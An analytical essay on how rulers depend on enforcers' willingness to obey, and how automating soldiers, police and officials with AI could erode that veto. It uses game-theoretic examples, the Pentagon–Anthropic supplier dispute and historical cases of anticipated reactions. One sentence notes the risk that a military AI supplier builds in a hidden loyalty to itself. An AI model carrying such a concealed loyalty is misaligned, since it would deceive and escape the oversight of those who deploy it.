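Enforcers can also restrain a ruler without an open mutiny. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite collective agency and the state*, argues that a ruler's threats are more credible when they are easier to carry out, and that elites can make them easier or harder. Elites want the state to discipline misbehaving members of their group, but not to abuse its power over all of them. So they comply when a threat serves their common interest and withhold compliance when it doesn't. An officer corps could do the same by arresting a corrupt general promptly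 but taking weeks to find troops for an attack on demonstrators. A ruler who has learned which orders will be stalled will stop giving them, so the historical record will show no refusal.

Rulers know all this. Chenoweth lists what they now do about it:

- train soldiers and police to regard friendly protesters as agents of a foreign enemy
- pay their inner circle in advance
- split up the security forces, so that one part can defect without the rest
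- give the dirtiest work to men in plain clothes
- purge people whose loyalty they doubt, and jail or even execute the disloyal

These measures make it harder for enforcers to refuse together, but some have drawbacks for the ruler. Keeping commanders apart prevents them from plotting together, but because they also can't find out whether he keeps his promises to the others, his promises become less credible. A divided army is also worse at fighting foreign armies.

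Closer supervision may work better. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) models front-line soldiers who can either fight the enemy or keep an unofficial peace. Both fighting and peace are stable when commanders enforce their orders weakly. Once enforcement is strong enough that the pressure to fight outweighs what the soldiers gain from peace, only fighting is stable. In the First World War, some British and German units quietly avoided killing each other. British commanders stopped much of this by ordering raids, because headquarters could check whether a raid had taken place.

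AI could supervise enforcers in this way while they are still human. The Belgrade police could not have used their excuse if a system had logged when each officer received an order and filmed what he did next.

### An example with ten units

Replacing enforcers with machines has a different effect. Suppose ten units serve a ruler who needs six of them to stay in power. Each unit would like to refuse, but will do so only if it expects at least three others to refuse too.

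All ten units obey if each expects the others to obey, and all ten refuse if each expects the others to refuse. Both outcomes are stable because no unit wants to switch alone. No split between obeying and refusing is stable. If two units refuse, each sees only one other refusing and goes back to obeying. If four refuse, each of them sees three others refusing and continues, while the six still obeying see four refusals and join in.

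Now let the ruler replace some of the units with machines that always obey.

| Machine units | Human units | Could the humans refuse together? | Units left to the ruler if they did | Does he fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 7 | 3 | No | 7 | No |

The human units lose their veto once six units are machines, because the ruler needs only six. The four human units could still refuse together, but he would survive without them. With seven machine units, the three human ones are still almost a third of his forces, but they can no longer reach their threshold, since each has only two others to count on.

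The veto also weakens before it disappears. At the start, any five of the ten units can bring the ruler down by refusing to obey. Once five of the units are machines, all five human units have to refuse, so he can stay in power by paying one of them well enough.

In general, if a ruler has N units and needs n of them, the human units can veto his orders only while there are at least N − n + 1 of them. If each unit refuses only when it expects t others to refuse, there must also be at least t + 1 human units. Here those minimums are five and four, so at least five human units are needed. If the ruler needed nine of his ten units, two refusals would be enough to bring him down, but the veto would still require four human units, because each would refuse only if it expected three others to.

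The example makes several assumptions:

- The units are equally useful, and a machine unit is as good as a human one. In a real crisis the guards at the palace matter more than a garrison 500 kilometres away.
- The machines obey every order and don't need the human units for fuel, ammunition or repairs.
- The human units can't disable the machines, and their thresholds stay the same as the machines arrive. Soldiers who could expect machines to attack them would probably want more company before refusing.
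- Everyone knows all these numbers.

The last assumption matters. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) estimates a model of coups from a family of games in which a regime is more likely to fall the more people act against it. With full information, such a game can have several stable outcomes, like the two in the example. If people are unsure how strong the regime is, a single outcome remains, in which each person acts if the regime looks weaker than some cut-off. In that case the veto would depend on what soldiers believe about the machines. Units that overestimated them might stop considering refusal after the ruler had bought three, so he gains from parading his robots before they work properly. Units that doubted the machines might refuse and lose when he had eight.

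The soldiers could also see what was coming and act while they still had five units. But they would have to agree on this without the ruler finding out, and he has every reason to introduce the machines as help for his soldiers instead of as their replacements.

### How much of the work machines do

By late 2026, no government was known to have an army or police force that could work without people. The war in Ukraine had gone furthest in replacing soldiers on the front line. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, and in July 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to such machines. People steered the machines from further back, though some drones could follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight if jamming cut the link to the pilot. Ukraine was short of soldiers and so had a strong reason to replace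 them with machines, but President Zelensky said in January 2025 that its forces still numbered 880,000.

A remote pilot can still refuse to fire, but a supervisor can watch his screen and hand the controls to someone else, which is harder to do with a soldier in the street.

Police have automated surveillance, and to some extent fines, much more than arrests. Many countries use speed cameras to issue fines with little human involvement. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but the agencies still needed officers to knock on doors. When Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, they controlled both the robot and the bomb it carried.

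Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers, because much of their work is making decisions on paper. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated system to calculate welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, a step staff had previously checked. The system, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful demands for money. Staff who knew the method was wrong could complain, and some did, but the demands went out whether or not they cooperated.

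Chenoweth said in 2025 that governments were using AI mainly to control information, repress selectively and divide their opponents. Chenoweth did not include preventing defections among these main uses. In terms of the example, then, governments have made some units smaller but have not yet replaced any. The danger it describes has not arrived, but the example suggests that the time to start worrying is well before the last soldier is replaced.

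### Dependence on the people who build and maintain the machines

Machines that always obey still need people to build them, supply the chips, update the software and repair what breaks. The ruler's dependence would therefore shift to engineers and companies, who could refuse as soldiers have done. This counts against any version of the dissolution thesis that predicts a ruler who needs nobody, though it is less clear how much protection this dependence would give.

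A foreign supplier can be in a stronger position than a soldier, because the ruler can't arrest him. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to the coast of Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with naval drones. Ukraine had no other network to turn to and no way to compel him. (Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, which is a reminder that a supplier's veto need not fall on tyrants.)

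How quickly a refusal takes effect also matters. The refusal of the police in Belgrade decided the outcome in an afternoon. A company that runs its model on its own servers could cut a government off within hours, but if the government holds a copy of the model, the company can withhold only future versions. Governments can also download models that developers have published for anyone to run, and nobody can withdraw those. A technician's refusal to service robots may have no effect for a month, so it restrains a ruler who is planning for the next ten years more than one who has to survive the next few days.

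Suppliers are also easier to replace than the units in the example. That ruler needed six of the ten units, so five refusals were enough. If five companies can each supply what he needs and he needs only one, all five have to refuse. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

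Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, partly because a single supplier could build in a hidden loyalty to itself. With this common safeguard, however, one supplier can stop a leader who is misusing the systems only if the others could not quickly take over its share of the work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a supplier's refusal led to an open conflict with the United States government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. In October, Anthropic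 asked the full court to rehear the case.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

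The government's argument is reasonable. An army that depends on a system needs to know that the manufacturer won't change it in the middle of an operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide what the armed forces may do. But a supplier's veto consists of its ability to influence the models. If that ability disqualifies a supplier, governments will prefer suppliers who have given it up, and ordinary purchasing decisions will reduce the dependence that the reply relies on.

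As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head at the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with advanced AI. Losing one supplier and having to switch was a real setback for the Pentagon, but Anthropic's refusal was far from a veto.

The case involves a democracy and a disagreement over terms of use, so it can't show what would happen if a leader demanded help with a coup. More companies might refuse then, and their employees might too. A dictator could also do much worse to a company than call it a risk. Anthropic was able to go to court, and one court ruled in its favour. Dragu and Polborn (2021) describe a long-standing view that written rights are only "parchment barriers", because their effect depends entirely on how consistently officials observe them. A supplier's legal protection therefore depends on officials who will carry out a judgment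 against their own government, and those officials are among the people AI might replace.

### What the coercion critique takes for granted

Koch, Orwell and Ginsberg explain people's submission by the force their rulers command, but say much less about why soldiers and police obey those rulers. Security forces usually do obey, as they did in Iran and Tanzania, where they fired on crowds and both governments survived. Kavka shows that this could happen even if most of the men disliked their orders. But on his account, they obey because of what they expect of one another, so the same men might behave quite differently a week later if those expectations changed.

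*State Coercion and Force* (Morris, 2011) disputes the common belief that a state's power is essentially coercive. Morris argues that the authority a state claims comes before the force it uses, and that a legitimate state should need much less force than others. This fits enforcers particularly well, since no government can assign a second policeman to coerce every policeman. It also helps to explain why police in Belgrade stopped obeying Milošević. He had just lost an election, so each officer knew that he no longer had the right to give orders, and that the other officers knew it too. A machine built to be loyal to one person would have kept obeying him even though he had lost.

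Serbia and Madagascar are evidence that enforcers have sometimes had a real choice about whether to use force. Critics who stress coercion could hold that they never did, and that AI would therefore take no veto from them. But if enforcers did sometimes have a choice, then the more important force is, the more it matters that people have had to agree to use it. Koch wrote as though the state could run without the consent of the people who staff it. That was wrong in 1984, but automation would make it possible.

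## If people could rarely refuse, does AI take anything from them?

If the critics of the consent theory are right, most people have seldom been able to stop a ruler. This could seem oddly reassuring about AI, since nobody can lose a power they never had. Call this the low-baseline inference:

1. Most people, most of the time, have been unable to refuse successfully.
2. A power that people can seldom use does little to restrain a ruler.
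3. AI can remove only as much restraint as there was.
4. So AI takes little from most people.

There is plenty of evidence that successful refusal is rare. The second step is the weak point, because a ruler who expects people to refuse a policy may hold back from it, so they never have to refuse.

### Restraint that leaves no trace

In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described how someone can overlook this kind of influence even while subject to it. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy and replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had missed most of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to each possible move, and avoided the moves that would have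 caused trouble. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

Even a police state may hold back in this way. When war began in September 1939, the German government abolished extra pay for overtime and night work and suspended paid holidays. Strikes were illegal and the Nazis had destroyed the unions, but many workers stayed away or worked slowly, and by early 1940 the government had restored most of what it had taken. The historian Tim Mason argued that Nazi leaders feared another November 1918, when mutinies and strikes had brought down the monarchy. Other historians think he exaggerated this fear, but the government did give way to workers who had no legal means of opposing it.

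Fear of refusal doesn't always make rulers gentler, though. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery gradually. It rejected the idea and banned black people from preaching. The threat of refusal protects people only if their ruler finds it easier to avoid provoking them than to make refusal harder.

### How a small chance of refusal restrains a ruler

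Suppose a ruler adopts a policy only if

G > p × L

Here G is what he gains from the policy, p is the chance that it provokes a successful refusal, and L is what he would lose if that happened. The deterrent is p × L. Suppose L is 1,000 and he is considering a new tax worth 50 to him.

| Chance of successful refusal | Deterrent | Does he impose the tax? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | No |
| 1% | 10 | Yes |
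| 0% | 0 | Yes |

If AI cuts the chance that refusal succeeds from 10 percent to 1 percent, people lose a protection that mattered, even though refusal would usually have failed. If the chance was already 1 percent, cutting it to zero removes a deterrent of only 10, which was too small to spare them the tax anyway. The low-baseline inference therefore holds only when the chance of successful refusal was already too small to protect people.

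Counting successful refusals would not reveal that people had lost most of their power, and could even suggest that they had gained some. When people have a 10 percent chance of defeating the tax, the ruler never imposes it, so they never defeat it. If their chance falls to 1 percent, he does impose it, and they occasionally defeat it.

The 10 percent is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that governments hesitate to shoot protesters because doing so can start a conflict with their own population, and they lose such conflicts "somewhere between 5 and 20 percent of the time". The commenter gives no source. With a loss of 1,000, that range would give a deterrent of 50 to 200.

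The size of a ruler's possible loss matters as much as the chance of it. A ruler who expects a successful uprising to kill him, as one killed Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989, may put the loss at 100,000. A 1 percent chance of that loss is then a deterrent of 1,000, and removing it would free him to do a great deal. So the reassuring argument holds only if refusal hardly ever worked and rulers had little to fear from the rare occasions when it did.

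AI could reduce both the chance of refusal and the loss it would cause, L. In the strike example, automation lowered L by reducing what a stoppage cost the employer. If AI halved both, the deterrent would fall by three-quarters, from 100 to 25. It could also fall suddenly, as in the ten-unit example, where the soldiers lost their veto as soon as the sixth machine arrived.

The effect also depends on how much a policy is worth to the ruler. If the deterrent falls from 100 to 10, he still adopts a policy worth 500 and still avoids one worth 5. And p has to be the extra risk the policy creates. If he believes his people are just as likely to revolt whether he taxes them lightly or heavily, the risk of revolt gives him no reason to tax them lightly.

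AI might also increase the chance of refusal in some countries. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that, by gathering intelligence on dissidents, also produces information about how good or bad the status quo is. People expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can give them a chance to coordinate. The model shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

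### Whether fear of revolution won the vote

The extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe is probably the best-known case of rulers giving something up to avoid a revolt. In Britain, men with property controlled Parliament and could expect poorer voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that these men shared power because they feared revolution.

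A frightened elite could have given the poor money instead of the vote, but it couldn't make a believable promise to keep paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this as a commitment problem in its background paper on that year's economics prize. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can carry out a revolution in some years but not in others, and they know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote solves this problem by letting them set taxes in later years.

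In an invented example of the model, a poor family normally receives 10 a year. It would receive 20 in any year the elite paid as much as it could, and 15 every year after a revolution, which would destroy much of the country's wealth. The family values each year's income at nine-tenths of the same income a year earlier. A revolution is therefore worth a total of 150 to the family, and the vote, which brings 20 every year, is worth 200.

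| How often revolution is possible | Value of payments made only in those years | What prevents a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| One year in ten | 119 | Only the vote |
| One year in two | 155 | Payments are enough |

People who can often threaten a revolution accept money from the elite because they can rely on being paid often. When such threats are rarely possible, people know they may wait many years for the next payment, so the elite has to offer them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

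This is a problem for the low-baseline inference, because in the model the people who can seldom revolt win the larger and more lasting concession. But the model assumes that a revolution always succeeds in the years when it is possible, so it covers people who rarely get the chance to revolt, but not people whose revolts would probably fail. It also assumes that the revolutionaries can deny the rewards to anyone who didn't take part, which removes the free-rider problem that Olson and Tullock thought decisive. Evidence that people could actually threaten their rulers has to come from history.

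Some of that evidence is good. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, told Parliament that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The country had seen two decades of riots, most recently by farm labourers in 1830. In the calmer 1850s, the House of Commons was largely hostile to further reform. It passed a second reform act in 1867, after an economic slump and a riot in Hyde Park, and working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency. Sweden's conservatives accepted voting reform in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and large protests at home.

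Rulers have also made concessions after revolutions in other countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Dutch king, William II, had faced only minor disturbances but accepted a liberal constitution and said he had turned from a conservative into a liberal in twenty-four hours. This is very close to what Friedrich described, since the king was reacting to something the Dutch had not done.

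Grey's words are weaker evidence than they seem, because he had to win over conservatives and a warning about revolution could help him do that whether or not he believed it. His act also raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million others without a vote. In the basic model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority gives them no assurance about the future. The reforms of 1867 and 1918 fit the theory better.

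Historians still disagree about how close Britain came to revolution in 1832. The theory can hold even if it was not very close, because the landowners stood to lose nearly everything they had, and a small chance of that could have been enough to persuade them.

The model also assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by saying that people become harder to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. If AI made revolution impossible, the elite would no longer need to share the vote to prevent one, and whether people kept it would depend on how well courts, parties and officials could defend it without the threat of revolution.

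### Soldiers and workers instead of revolutionaries

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and concludes that fear of revolt is unlikely to have been the driving force. Across countries, democracy has little correlation with how heavily armed the citizens are. Libyans owned 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air force to help them overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

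This evidence does not really address Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. They describe riots, strikes and collapsing armies, hardly any of which depended on how many people owned guns. Von Knebel also mentions the reply that people don't need to be able to win, as long as putting them down would hurt the rulers. He doesn't refute this reply, which is the same point as the deterrence example. He also chose to study transitions that rulers started or helped along, which leaves out revolutions, where revolt mattered most.

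Von Knebel's own explanation is still plausible. He argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed large armies, which were easier to raise when soldiers had political rights. Many European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for wars, and taxpayers asked for a say in return. Later, industry needed educated workers, which made universal schooling more attractive to those in power. Von Knebel admits that the point about schooling is less convincing for any one factory owner, who would have had to wait decades for a small share of the benefit.

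If he is right, the low-baseline inference fails in a different way. Most conscripts never mutinied, so a historian would find few refusals. But a ruler who wanted them to fight well had to offer them something, because an unwilling soldier can hide, desert or shoot over the enemy's head. Suppose an elite loses 50 by granting the vote and gains 100 from having more willing soldiers. It benefits from granting the vote even if it has no fear of revolution. If AI-controlled machines do nine-tenths of the fighting, the gain from more willing soldiers falls to 10, and the elite would do better to keep the vote to itself.

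Von Knebel expects much the same to happen with work, so letting people vote could come to burden elites without benefiting them. He thinks governments that still provided basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, could be very stable. He doesn't expect drones to replace soldiers entirely in the near term, and he thinks the need for war taxes could keep protecting people for a while.

Both explanations may cover only a minority of cases. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every democratisation since 1800 and found that deliberate choice, whether to avert revolution or to motivate soldiers, could help explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers blundered while trying to keep power. Some called elections they expected to win, some started wars and lost them, and others ignored unrest until it overthrew them.

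This counts against the idea that rulers calculate p × L correctly, and suggests that they often underestimate their people. But it doesn't make AI matter less, because a ruler with obedient machines could survive many of the mistakes that ended earlier dictatorships, such as calling an election and losing it.

Treisman's figure also concerns only the largest concession a ruler can make. A dictator who would never give up power may still keep bread cheap. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that the ruling elites of nineteenth-century Britain and Prussia conceded on trade to avoid conceding on the vote. Someone who studied only the election laws would miss this popular influence.

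On the whole, the European evidence suggests that refusal was unlikely to succeed but far from hopeless, and AI takes the most from people in that situation. We can learn much less from this evidence about groups like the indigenous people in Wright's example, whom the settlers neither needed nor greatly feared.

### Finding a veto that nobody uses

It is hard to know why a country is quiet. The ruler may be avoiding whatever would cause trouble, people may have given up because they expect him to crush them, or they may be content. AI would take a great deal from people whose ruler is avoiding trouble and very little from people who have given up, but a visitor might not be able to tell which country is which.

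Campaign success rates don't settle the question either, because they cover only confrontations that happened. A ruler who saw that a policy would bring him down had strong reason to drop it, so the refusals most likely to succeed may be missing from the data.

Friedrich suggested looking for reversals. If a group has once forced a government to undo a decision, the government has probably been taking that group into account in many others. In January 1977, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced cuts to food subsidies. About 80 people died in the riots that followed, and he restored the subsidies within days. From the late 1980s, the subsidised loaf cost five piastres, and no government dared to raise the price until June 2024, although they did make the loaf smaller. The riots were part of the reason that poor Egyptians, many of them too young to remember 1977, got nearly free bread for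 more than thirty years.

Egyptians did not revolt when the price quadrupled in 2024. The government may have judged that they were no longer able to, or only that twenty piastres was still too little to revolt over. A reversal shows that people had influence at the time, but not how long it lasts.

Researchers can also make a small threat and see whether officials respond. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted requests for help with welfare payments on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. Some requests hinted that people might act together if they got no help. According to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, 23 percent of counties answered an ordinary request and 31 percent answered one with the hint. Officials were also more likely to reply publicly.

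Nobody had protested, so this is direct evidence of an anticipated reaction. But answering a question on a website takes an official little effort. A threat to complain to higher levels of government worked almost as well, with 30 percent answering, and local officials may fear protests mainly because their superiors punish them for allowing any. The experiment shows that Chinese citizens have some influence over county offices, which is far less than a veto over the national government.

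The most useful test of the AI argument is what a government does when it can prevent refusal more easily. If it had been generous partly out of fear, it should become less generous. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, looked for this in China, where the police introduced a digital surveillance system at different times in different places. (This is Xu Xu, not the Xu who worked on the website experiment.) The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and a later phase added street cameras.

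Counties where the first phase was complete spent between 4 and 12 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 41 million yuan per county, more than the 29 million in extra security spending, so they were not just moving money from welfare to the police. After the cameras arrived, counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase on an average of 0.13.

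Xu's explanation is that when a government can't identify its determined opponents, it has to keep everyone else satisfied so that few people join them. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. People who had never thought of protesting would then lose money.

The evidence for the fall in generosity is weaker than that for the rise in repression. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete, and the counties that finished early may have differed from others in ways the statistics don't capture. Xu also examined the cameras' effect on public services and found fewer hospital beds than expected and smaller harvests, but no clear change in the number of school pupils or places in welfare homes. The smaller harvests could have causes unrelated to how much the government wanted to please farmers.

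These systems were also much cruder than current AI. They only made refusal easier to prevent, and the Chinese government still needed its people's work. Even so, if Xu is right, the government was already giving them less in return for staying quiet.
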